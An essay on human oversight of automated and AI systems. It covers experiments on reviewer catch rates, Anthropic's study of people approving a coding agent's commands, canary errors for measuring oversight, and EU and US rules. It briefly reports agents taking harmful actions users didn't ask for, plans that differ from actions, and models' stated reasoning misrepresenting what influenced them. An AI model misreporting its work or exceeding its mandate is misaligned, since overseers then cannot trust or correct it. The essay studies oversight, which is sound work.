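Better software makes the pharmacist's job harder in this sense. The first version leaves her one harmful error to find in every 500 orders and the new version one in every 1,250, and people miss more errors when errors are rare, as the radiologists did with cancers. Patients can still be safer with the new version. If she caught half of the first version's errors, one in every 1,000 orders would still contain a harmful error, compared with one in every 1,250 under the new version even if she caught none. Bainbridge's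 argument matters more for failures that these averages don't include. If someone corrupts the table of maximum doses overnight, the pharmacists have to notice quickly and do calculations that the software has been doing for them for years.

### Experiments on people and AI working together

The arithmetic allows a pair to do better or worse than either member alone, so only experiments can show which is more common. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. To combine results from different tasks, the paper expressed each difference in performance in standard deviations, using a measure called Hedges' *g*.

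On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46, but where the AI was better, the combination fell short of the AI by 0.54.

Two of the experiments show this pattern clearly because they used the same design and an equally accurate AI:

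| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

With the hotel reviews, the machine was more accurate than people, but they made its results worse, so they must have overruled it more often when it was right than when it was wrong. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. In more than 95% of the systems they studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer, so it matters a great deal how well people choose between that answer and their own.

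If the pharmacy followed this pattern, a pharmacist and the first version of the software might do better together than either alone, because she checks better than the software does. With a much better version, the pair would probably do worse than the software alone. But the pattern is an average over very different tasks, and individual results varied widely.

The 2024 analysis covered mostly older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated it for generative AI, using 1,955 results from 420 papers, with almost no overlap with the earlier set. People and AI together again did better than people alone, by 0.53. In the 171 results where researchers had also measured the AI alone, the combination again did worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.35 (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52).

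The pattern survived a large change in the technology, but the new figures need some caution. AI agents found and selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the three researchers checked only 30 papers at each step. Fewer than one result in ten included the AI working alone, and those experiments may be unusual. Both analyses are also slightly unfair to the combination, because they compare it with whichever of the person or the AI did better in each experiment. The winner may have been partly lucky, and a manager has to pick one before seeing the results.

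The two analyses differ on explanations. In the 2024 analysis, showing people the AI's reasons made no significant difference, but in the 2026 analysis it was associated with larger gains over people alone. Both suggest giving the person and the AI different parts of the task, though the 2024 analysis found only three experiments that did this, too few to settle anything. In the 2026 analysis, dividing the work was associated with better results than people alone, and better results than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone. Vaccaro and colleagues call these comparisons exploratory, since experiments that divide the work may differ in other ways too. The results fit the earlier advice to let the software calculate the dose and have the pharmacist judge whether this patient can tolerate it.

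According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most empirical research on AI oversight consists of controlled studies of artificial checking tasks, and researchers are only beginning to study how people oversee AI at work.

### Nurses given right and wrong predictions

An average over all cases can hide what happens in the few where the machine is wrong, which matter most to a reviewer. Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods tested this with 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses, in an experiment described in Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025). Each participant reviewed 10 patient cases and rated, from 0 to 10, their concern that the patient would soon need emergency care. They always saw the patient's vital signs and lab results. Depending on the condition, they also saw an AI's prediction as a percentage,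 its notes on the relevant data, both or neither.

Accurate AI predictions improved the participants' performance by 50–60%. When the prediction was most wrong, performance worsened by more than 100%, even when notes beside the prediction didn't support it. These percentages measure how well the participants' ratings matched the patients' condition, so they aren't catch rates. But they show that wrong predictions led people to judge a patient's condition less accurately than they would have without the AI, even with the patient's data in front of them.

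The researchers were surprised by how little the notes mattered. The prediction appeared as a solid red bar, and Rayo said it "swept everything else away". A less prominent display might have done less damage. Most participants were undergraduates. Experienced nurses might resist a wrong prediction better, but 12 nurses are too few to tell.

Morey and his colleagues recommend testing people and AI together, using cases where the AI does well, badly and somewhere in between. If the pharmacy tested its software only on orders that it handled correctly, the managers would see pharmacists working faster and making fewer mistakes, but would learn nothing about how often pharmacists catch the software's mistakes.

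### Anthropic's test of people approving an agent's commands

The largest recent experiment on catching a machine's errors comes from Anthropic, which sells the machine, Claude Code. Claude Code is a coding agent that writes and runs software for its users, and by default it used to ask them to approve many of its actions. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) announced that an automated check would do this instead for most subscribers, and gave the experiment's results in support.

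A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and recorded whether each of them stopped a dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) did, while the automated check blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. The testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after they had answered 50 or more requests. The automated check's rate didn't change with the length of the session.

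The experiment also gives a rare measurement of shared blind spots. The automated check missed 116 dangerous commands, and people stopped only six of those, or 5%. Of the 937 it blocked, people stopped 137, or 15%. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The testers weren't reviewing the automated check's answers, so deference to it can't explain the gap. Some commands were probably harder to recognise as dangerous. Adding a person after the automated check would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

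There are good reasons not to apply the 13.6% figure to other workplaces. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so a mistake would have had no consequences for them. They knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful, but they didn't know what the study was measuring. They were also approving an agent's actions while doing other work, whereas a pharmacist reviewing chemotherapy orders is doing only that and knows that a patient's life may depend on the review.

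Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, because an agent that interrupts its users less is easier to sell. The company designed the automated check, chose the comparison and published the figures. The figures cover only dangerous commands, so they don't show how many safe ones the check would have blocked, and a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. An earlier version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says the check doesn't replace careful human review for high-stakes infrastructure.

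Anthropic also reports that in real use, among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. But users chose their own mode, and the two groups may also do different kinds of work. The experiment is stronger evidence. Even if real reviewers caught three times the share of dangerous commands caught in the experiment, they would still stop fewer than half.

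### Whether more automation has to mean less control

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman (2020) argues in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* that a good design can have high levels of both automation and human control, although these results seem to suggest that people lose control of a machine as it does more. He says Sheridan's ten-step scale misled designers by putting full human control at one end and full automation at the other, so that every increase in one looked like a loss of the other. He gives each its own axis. A surgical robot, for example, automates a great deal but lets the surgeon make more precise cuts than before.

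Shneiderman recommends high levels of both automation and human control for complex, poorly understood work. In the pharmacy, this might mean software that calculates every dose but lets the pharmacist see the patient's earlier doses, change an assumption and watch the result change. He favors automation for airbags, which have to act faster than any person could, and human control for playing the piano, which people do for the satisfaction of doing it themselves. He also sees danger at both extremes. His example of too much automation is MCAS, and his example of too much human control is letting drunk drivers start their cars.

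His examples show that such designs exist, but he doesn't measure how often their users catch a mistake. A pharmacist can have all the controls she needs and still approve whatever the software proposes. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They warn that a poor design can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but don't have the means to do it. By that test, a claim of high human control needs evidence of how often people catch mistakes.

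Mitchell and colleagues argue that current AI agents fail the test, and that the failure gets worse with use. An agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than a person can read them. The user has to supervise the agent while also trying to get a job done, so approval becomes a habit. The user also gets less practice at the underlying work and becomes less able to tell a good result from a bad one. If developers then train the next version on users' approvals, careless approvals count as evidence of good work, and the agent may learn to produce confident summaries that users approve without checking. The same could happen in the pharmacy if the vendor retrained its software on every order a pharmacist had released.

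Some links in this chain have more support than others. Anthropic's experiment fits the claim that attention fades during a session. The evidence that people lose skills is thinner and includes many self-reports, and Mitchell and colleagues describe the training loop as a potential problem. Breaks may be enough to restore attention, since people in Mackworth's wartime test who rested every half hour kept up their performance. But lost skill takes practice to recover, and someone who never learned to check a dose without software has no skill to restore.

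To the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines, Mitchell and her co-authors reply that people using a search engine only have to evaluate what it gives them, while people using an agent have to authorise actions and foresee the consequences. The distinction is fair, but it doesn't show that people can't learn the harder task. Mitchell and her co-authors don't think oversight is hopeless either. They want developers and employers to design for the reviewer's attention and skill, which is close to what Shneiderman wants.

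### A model of when the AI should decide alone

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models a person and an AI who each have some evidence about an unknown quantity, and part of that evidence is the same. The person knows how reliable the AI is but treats its advice as entirely new evidence, a mistake economists call correlation neglect.

One of their medical examples shows why the overlap matters. Suppose one person in 1,000 has a disease, and a doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If one flags a patient and the other's opinion is unknown, the chance that the patient has the disease is 6.5%. If both flag the patient based on separate evidence, the chance is 83%. But if both are reacting to the same shadow on the same X-ray, the chance is still 6.5%, and a doctor who takes the agreement as confirmation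 will treat many healthy people.

The general model measures evidence by its precision, which is higher when the evidence narrows down the answer more. Let *b* be the precision of what everyone knows beforehand, *h* the precision of the person's own evidence, *a* that of the AI's, and *λ* the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. With *T* = *b* + *h* + *a*, the average squared error is

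- 1/(*b* + *h*) for the person alone
- 1/(*b* + *a*) for the AI alone
- 1/*T* + 2*λa*/*T*² for a person who uses the AI's advice but ignores the overlap.

The last term is the penalty for overlap. It is zero if the AI's evidence is all new to the person. The table uses *b* = *h* = 1 and an overlap of 60%, with the lowest error in bold:

| Precision of the AI's evidence | Person alone | Person with AI | AI alone |
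|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | **0.500** | 0.504 | 0.833 |
| 1.0 | 0.500 | **0.467** | 0.500 |
| 1.5 | 0.500 | 0.433 | **0.400** |

A weak AI makes the person slightly worse, because she counts some of her own evidence twice and learns little new. An AI about as good as she is helps her, and together they do better than either alone. When the AI is clearly better, listening to it still improves her answer, but their combined answer is worse than the AI's own. If she allowed correctly for the evidence they share, she would never do worse than either alone. In the last row, her error would then be 0.397, just below the AI's.

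When the overlap is below 50%, a person with the AI's advice always does better than the person alone. With these values of *b* and *h*, an assisted person is never the best choice when the overlap is above 75%. Amin and colleagues conclude that if AI keeps improving and people don't get better at using it, the AI will eventually do better alone.

The model's result matches the meta-analyses' finding that a much stronger AI tends to do best without a person. But Amin and colleagues didn't test the model on data, and they leave measuring overlap in real work to future research. The model also omits some of the ways reviewers fail, since it assumes that the person always pays attention and knows exactly how reliable the AI is. And it assumes that an assisted person blends two estimates, while the pharmacy's reviewer has to approve or stop a particular order.

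Its most practical suggestion is to give the reviewer different evidence. The pharmacist adds little by repeating the software's calculation with the same recorded weight. If she or a nurse weighs the patient again, the overlap falls and she can catch an error that the software can't detect. Amin and colleagues likewise recommend training AI to predict what people miss instead of what they already know.

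### Letting the machine check the person

The pharmacy can also reverse the order, with the pharmacist checking each prescription first and the software then looking for errors she missed. She misses 10 harmful errors in an average month. If the errors the software misses were independent of the ones she misses, it would catch eight of the 10 and leave two, the same as when it went first. If the software missed every error she missed, all 10 would remain.

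The error rate is therefore at most 0.0010, which is no worse than the pharmacist alone, provided that she handles the software's alarms sensibly. It was 0.0014 when she reviewed the software's work. The rate is lower when the software checks her work because she forms her own judgement before the software can influence it, and the software checks an order just as thoroughly when someone senior has already approved it.

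She may still become less careful because she knows the software will check the order after her. If the software catches half of her misses, the pair will do worse than she used to do alone only if her own error rate more than doubles, from 0.0010 to above 0.0020. The managers should therefore keep measuring her own error rate after the software arrives.

False alarms can also make this arrangement less effective. If the software flags one order in 20, she has to deal with about 500 alarms a month to find at most 10 errors, and she may start dismissing them by habit. One solution is for the machine to act by itself in a few clear cases. Shneiderman mentions train control systems that stop drivers from taking a curve too fast, and ignition locks that stop drunk drivers from starting the car, though he gives no figures for how much harm they prevent. The pharmacy's software could similarly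 put a hold on any dose above the maximum, which she could remove only with a second pharmacist.

Having the machine check the person saves no labour, because the person still checks every order. It makes sense for chemotherapy, where the effort of a check is tiny compared with the harm an error could do, but not for refills.

### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

If the software has to go first to save time, or if the law requires a person to oversee it whatever the error rates, the managers can still try to help the reviewer catch more of its errors. One way is to hide the software's answer until the pharmacist has recorded her own. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this to prevent anchoring, and note that it also leaves a record. In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues reported that designs that make people think before accepting an AI's answer can reduce overreliance.

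The radiologists in the MASAI trial also read each mammogram before turning on the AI's marks. The trial shows that busy professionals can work this way, but because it tested several changes at once, it doesn't show how much the order of the steps contributed to the results.

Judging first doesn't remove automation bias completely, because the pharmacist still has to decide what to do when she and the software disagree. Suppose she independently finds 10 of the software's 20 misses but defers to the software on four of them. Her catch rate is again 30%, but the managers can now see the cause by counting how often she changed a right answer to a wrong one. They can also have a second pharmacist settle disagreements about chemotherapy.

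This design takes as much work as a full check, because she is doing a full check. People may also dislike it. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that users prefer systems that do less to prevent overreliance, so the managers shouldn't choose a design based on which one the staff like more.

### Reviewing plans instead of single steps

An agent that carries out long tasks can ask for approval dozens of times a day, and no one can think hard about every request. The user can instead review a whole plan before the agent starts. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of single requests, which suggests that they read plans more carefully.

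This is weak evidence that reviewing plans prevents more harm than reviewing single steps. A user may reject a harmless plan just because they would prefer to do the job differently. Plans may also deserve rejection more often, since most single requests are routine. To compare the two, someone would have to put the same errors into plans and into single steps and count how many reviewers caught in each.

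An agent's actions may also differ from its plan. Mitchell and colleagues cite research by Dhanorkar and colleagues in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for its actions. If the pharmacy's agent plans to "update the dose limits for three drugs" and then enters one of them in milligrams instead of micrograms, the plan won't show the error.

Mitchell and her co-authors suggest reviewing work in batches, which would help with this. The agent finishes a sensible unit of work and then shows all its changes beside the original. The pharmacist would see three old limits next to three new ones, and a thousandfold jump would stand out. The changes must not take effect until she approves them, so the method suits edits to a table but not irreversible actions such as sending an email.

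Fewer requests should also help people stay alert. In Anthropic's experiment, testers early in a session caught about three times as many dangerous commands as those who had already answered 50 or more requests, but even the early testers caught only about one in six. The managers could reduce requests further by blocking the most dangerous actions outright and letting simple programs check whatever needs no judgement, so that the pharmacist sees only the decisions that need her judgement.

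### Planting errors to measure the catch rate

None of these designs comes with a catch rate that the pharmacy could adopt, so the managers have to measure their own. They can't rely on the approval rate, because it rises both when the software improves and when pharmacists stop checking. They can tell the two apart by planting errors. Mitchell and colleagues call these errors canaries, and suggest that a reviewer who misses them should get a break, a different task or more training.

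The method is the same as for measuring the pharmacists' own error rate, except that the managers have to plant errors that the software has missed or would probably miss, and show them with the software's approval attached. If they planted ordinary prescribing errors without that approval, the pharmacist might catch 90% of them, as she does when working alone, and the managers would wrongly conclude that she would catch as many of the software's mistakes.

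They also need enough planted errors. If she catches 6 of 20, her observed catch rate is 30%, but her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 54%, so it might still be above the 50% she needs. If she catches 30 of 100, the range is 21% to 40%, and the managers can conclude that the arrangement is worse than having her check the orders alone. The first version of the software leaves only 20 real errors a month, so the managers should again spread the planted ones out, perhaps at 10 a month.

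The test should also include correct orders, so that the managers can see how often she changes a right answer to a wrong one. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that people may start working to score well on the measure, which is another reason not to use the results against the staff.

The managers should repeat the measurement whenever the software changes. Amin and colleagues cite 2019 work by Bansal and colleagues, which found that an update can make an AI more accurate but make its users do worse, because they rely on it too much. If the catch rate is still below what the pharmacy needs, the managers can go back to having pharmacists check chemotherapy orders themselves, with the software checking afterwards.

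## Tasks assigned to a human or a machine whatever the error rates

If only error rates and costs mattered, a good enough machine could be given any task, however critical. But some people argue, and some laws require, that a person should make certain decisions even if a machine would make fewer mistakes. Other tasks have to go to a machine because no person can react in time.

A rule that reserves a task for humans does harm whenever a machine is better at it, so anyone who wants the rule should be able to explain what the people affected get in return.

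### Reasons, responsibility and respect

A person can give reasons for a decision, so someone who loses a job, a benefit or their freedom can ask why, and can then show that a fact was wrong or that a rule didn't apply. In 2013 a Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison after seeing his risk score from a commercial program called COMPAS. The program's maker kept secret how it calculated scores, and Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge his score without knowing this. The state's supreme court upheld the sentence in 2016, but ruled that a score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. It also required written warnings about the program's limits.

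An obvious objection is that ignoring a program that predicts reoffending better than judges do means locking up more people who would have done no harm. The reasons people give for their decisions are also less reliable than they look. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers picked the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers chose the right-hand pair almost four times as often as the left-hand one, but when asked why, nobody mentioned its position. Language models have a similar weakness. *To Boldly Go Where AI Must Not Go Alone* (Lehle and Kaesmayr, 2026) cites research by Turpin and colleagues in which models' written reasoning misrepresented what had influenced their answers.

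A stated reason is worth having even if it didn't cause the decision, because someone can check whether it's true and whether it justifies the result. This supports a right to checkable reasons and to an appeal heard by a person. It is a much weaker argument for having a person make the first decision, since a simple program may list the rule and the facts it applied more reliably than a busy official does.

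Another argument for giving a task to a person is that a person can be held responsible for mistakes. A pharmacist who makes a fatal mistake can apologise, lose her licence or face a court, and none of this makes sense for a program. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that nobody could fairly be held responsible for a war crime that a fully autonomous weapon carried out, so using such weapons would be wrong. But punishing a pharmacist doesn't bring back a patient whom better software would have saved. Someone can also be responsible for a task without doing it. A company that runs driverless taxis can answer for their crashes, and a pharmacy's managers can answer for choosing the software and for how closely they watch it. The argument therefore justifies excluding a machine only while nobody has accepted responsibility for its work or has the means to exercise it.

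The argument from respect is harder to answer with error rates. Christof Heyns, a United Nations investigator, objected in a 2013 report that a machine deciding whom to kill would treat people as targets without anyone considering their lives. Many people object in a similar way, though less strongly, to a program refusing them a loan. The reply is that letting someone die because a less accurate human made the decision shows them little respect, and an official who processes a form without considering the applicant shows none. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the law professor Aziz Huq doubts that people should have such a right and suggests that a right to a well-calibrated machine decision might serve them better.

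Some versions of the argument don't depend on accuracy, though. Suppose a program could predict with 95% accuracy whether a patient would agree to chemotherapy. The hospital would still have to ask her, because her actual agreement, not a correct prediction of it, makes the treatment acceptable. The case is less clear if she is unconscious. A 2006 review by Shalowitz and colleagues found that relatives and other stand-ins predicted patients' treatment choices correctly only 68% of the time. If a program did better, refusing to consult it would mean giving more patients treatment they didn't want.

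Lehle and Kaesmayr try to state in general terms which steps people must keep. They call a step a non-delegable juncture if people set the standard for doing it well and that standard would stop making sense if a machine did the step. Their examples come from qualitative content analysis, in which researchers sort material such as interviews into categories. A person must decide which concepts are relevant, accept or reject each category, and test the categories by discussing them with other people. An AI may suggest categories, but it isn't a member of the community whose shared understanding the discussion tests. They say this holds however capable AI becomes. They make no empirical claim that their design improves anyone's work.

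On this definition, the pharmacy could delegate its dose check, because an overdose poisons the patient whoever approved it. The managers' decisions about how many errors to tolerate and how to weigh a death against a delay are better candidates for non-delegable junctures. No test set contains the right answers to those questions, so a machine can't have a lower error rate on them. But the definition is easy to abuse. A profession could try to protect its jobs by writing "a qualified member must do this" into its standards and then claiming that the step was non-delegable.

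### Human handlers

In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, Nathan Gabriel Wood proposes that the person who answers for a machine should be a handler, like the soldier who works with a combat dog. Even a well-trained dog can do something unexpected, and nobody can see into its mind, so armies make the handler responsible for deciding when to let it off the leash. Wood thinks people should treat opaque AI systems in war and medicine the same way.

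Wood starts from research by Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman, who found that the words people use about trust fall into four groups (reliable, capable, sincere and ethical). They combined the first two into performance trust and the other two into moral trust. An error rate is evidence about performance only. Wood argues that tests could also give people grounds to call an opaque weapon ethical, if it always held back when a target was unclear or many civilians were nearby. He is unsure whether a machine could be sincere, and counts this as an important difference between AI systems and dogs.

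Before the system enters service, the handler takes part in its training, sees its mistakes and tries to trick it, to learn when it's likely to fail. In the field, a commander may order a strike, but the handler has to judge whether using the system would be lawful and must refuse if the danger to civilians is too great. Afterwards the handler helps find out what went wrong and has a say in any retraining. Wood argues that this leaves no gap in responsibility, because the handler answers for what the system does.

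Wood also lists limits to the comparison with dogs. A fault in networked weapons can spread to many of them at once. AI systems fail because of bad data or enemy interference rather than fear, so the warning signs differ. Handlers may also grow too attached to a machine that is supposed to be expendable. He cites a report of a soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to recover a robot.

The proposal improves on naming someone to take the blame, because the handler gets training and the right to refuse. But it relies on handlers' "gut feelings" about when a system will fail, and nobody has measured how accurate those feelings are. In the pharmacy, a senior pharmacist who had tested the software with planted errors and could switch it off would be a reasonable handler. It would be unfair to make her answer personally for all 10,000 orders the software checks each month, since she can't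 know which ones it got wrong.

### What European law requires

People often confuse two rules in European law about human involvement. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers how companies design high-risk AI systems, a legal category that includes software for screening job applicants and safety components of some regulated products. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives individuals a right concerning decisions machines make about them.

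The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition of the text as amended to July 27, 2026, requires designs that people can effectively oversee while the system is in use. The measures must be in proportion to the system's risks, its autonomy and the context. As far as is appropriate, the people who oversee it must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it isn't working properly
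- remain aware of automation bias, which the article describes as "the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output"
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve each result, and it sets no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. A company could satisfy the article's second point, on automation bias, at least on paper, by giving reviewers a training course, even if they caught no more errors afterwards.

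The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have each verified and confirmed it. The official explanation, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, is that a wrong match can have serious consequences for the person. The two may work for the same organisation, and one may be the system's operator. The requirement doesn't apply to police, migration, border or asylum work where it is disproportionate under EU or national law, although a wrong match in such work can lead to an arrest or a deportation.

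Two reviewers can also make the same mistakes. If each catches 80 of a system's 100 wrong matches, four get through when their misses are independent, but 20 get through when the same look-alikes fool both. Checking separately stops one reviewer from copying the other, but it doesn't stop the same blurred photograph from misleading both.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed them with an amending law that came into force on July 27, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The law firm COBALT gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for systems in regulated products. The amending law (available on EUR-Lex) also lets the European Commission limit Article 14's duties for some products whose own safety rules protect people at least as well. The Commission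 has until August 2, 2027 to specify which products. If the invented pharmacy were in Europe, its dose checker would probably count as a medical device, so the August 2028 date would apply.

GDPR Article 22 has applied since May 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. There are three exceptions:

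- the decision is necessary for a contract with the person
- EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's rights
- the person has explicitly consented.

Under the first and third exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person have a human intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision. Even under an exception, the organisation can't normally use health data or other especially sensitive data unless the person has explicitly consented or a law allows it for reasons of substantial public interest.

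The rule's scope depends on how "solely" is interpreted. European data protection authorities say in their guidance that human involvement must be more than a token gesture, and that the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It held that automatically producing a credit score can itself be the decision if a lender draws strongly on the score, even if someone at the bank formally approves or refuses the loan.

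Article 22 has no exception for machines that are more accurate than people, so it applies whatever the error rates. But people can consent to an automated decision, so the article protects their choice more than it reserves the task for a human. That seems a sensible answer to the argument from respect, because a patient can choose the more accurate decision or insist that a person consider her case. In November 2025 the Commission proposed rewording the article to list when companies may make automated decisions. The proposal also specified that the contract exception could apply even where a person could have made the decision.

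### The American directive on autonomous weapons

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Defense Department issued in November 2012 and last updated in January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The current edition, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

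The directive doesn't require a person to approve each shot, so a commander can exercise judgement earlier, for instance by deciding where and for how long the weapon may operate. It also doesn't ban any particular weapon, an official told Breaking Defense when the 2023 edition came out. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before the forces use them. The exceptions include human-supervised systems that defend a ship or base against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle, provided the systems don't select people as targets. Garamone (2023) adds in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* that anyone who authorises, directs or operates such weapons must take appropriate care and follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement.

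The text may soon change. A presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending and criticized the routine confusion of terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised". The deadline was September 3, but no replacement appears to have come out by early October, so the January 2023 edition is still the one to use.

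In *Trust in AI*, Balis and O'Neill (2022) argue that critics' usual demand, "meaningful human control", is no longer an adequate response to military AI. They say that more oversight of the technology won't stop people from misusing it, and that armed forces should put more effort into training commanders who can both work with AI and challenge it. They write mainly about military decision-making and largely leave aside ethics and law, so they don't answer Heyns's objection. Their point about misuse holds even if a person approves every strike, because that person may approve a bad one.

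### Oversight that excuses a bad system

Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that rules like these can do harm. He examined 41 policies calling for people to oversee government algorithms. Most of the evidence he reviewed suggested that people can't do what the policies expect of them. He concluded that the rules make flawed algorithms look acceptable, because an agency can answer any criticism by pointing to the official who makes the final decision. The agency and the supplier then have less reason to fix the algorithm or ask whether the agency should use it at all.

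A defender of the AI Act can reply that it also sets requirements for risk management, data quality and accuracy, and that Article 14 presents oversight as a way to deal with risks that remain despite them. A reviewer who catches only some harmful decisions may also be better than none. If 20 of every 10,000 decisions are harmful and she stops six, six people benefit.

Both replies are correct, but neither helps if the agency would have rejected the algorithm had it known the reviewer would stop only six. Suppose it would tolerate at most 10 harmful decisions in every 10,000, and approved the algorithm assuming she would stop at least half. The agency has made 14 harmful decisions under a policy meant to prevent them. Green wants agencies to produce evidence that the algorithm suits the decision and that the proposed oversight works, and then to get public approval before using the algorithm.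 That would delay useful systems as well as harmful ones. For a critical task, I think the evidence is worth the delay unless the existing arrangement is clearly worse. Measuring the share of harmful decisions that the reviewer stops would supply much of that evidence.

Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) has a different worry, about who takes the blame when a complex system fails. She uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs that blame and so protects the system's reputation and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot had switched itself off, and the pilots had to take over suddenly in a confusing situation. More of the public discussion was about their mistakes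 than about how automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand at high altitude.

A crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 also fits her account. A self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier, but the software never predicted her path correctly. Uber disabled the car's built-in emergency braking whenever its own system was driving and relied on a safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, to intervene. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber wasn't criminally liable. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

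One reply to Elish is that the nearest person is sometimes at fault. Federal investigators found that Vasquez had been looking at her phone, and they named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. They also found that Uber had contributed to the crash by assessing safety risks poorly, supervising its drivers weakly and failing to guard against complacency. Blaming Vasquez was therefore justified but incomplete. Someone who watches a machine that rarely fails is likely to stop paying attention eventually, and the company that designs the job can foresee this better than the person who does it.

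### When a person's authority is real

Article 26 of the AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* reports experts' view that oversight depends on those qualities and can't address every problem. *EU AI Act human oversight*, a guide on an unofficial website, identifies authority as the quality most often missing. Its example is an overseer whose manager reviews every override as an exception.

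Polish job centres had this problem. From 2014 a program sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the result, but did so in fewer than one case in 100. This low figure is poor evidence that they agreed with the program's decisions, because researchers reported that clerks lacked time to consider the details and feared repercussions from their supervisors. Poland abolished the scheme after its constitutional court ruled against it.

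The invented pharmacy's managers can check whether a pharmacist who oversees the software has real authority by asking whether she has:

- enough knowledge to recognise a wrong dose without the software's help
- some information that didn't come from the software, such as the patient or the doctor on the phone
- time to use it, even on a busy day
- the power to stop an order without asking permission
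- something safe to do instead, such as preparing the order by hand
- protection from punishment if she stops an order in good faith and turns out to be wrong.

If she lacks any of these, the managers shouldn't count her as a safeguard or blame her for errors she couldn't stop. Reviewers sometimes change right answers to wrong ones, so the managers should still check her overrides to learn how often this happens. They should also check, in the same way, a sample of the orders she approved, because if they question only overrides, the easiest way for her to avoid trouble is to approve everything.

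### Tasks too fast for people

An airbag has to inflate within about a twentieth of a second of a crash, and a driver needs at least a fifth of a second to react. A human would therefore have a 100% error rate at triggering the airbag, so nobody proposes putting a human in the loop.

Fighter pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they have lost their bearings, are concentrating on a target or have passed out in a tight turn. Such crashes had caused about three-quarters of pilot deaths in the F-16. In 2014 the US Air Force began equipping F-16s with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which continually compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If the aircraft is about to reach the last point at which it could still avoid the ground, the system rolls it upright, pulls up at about five times the force of gravity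 and returns control to the pilot.

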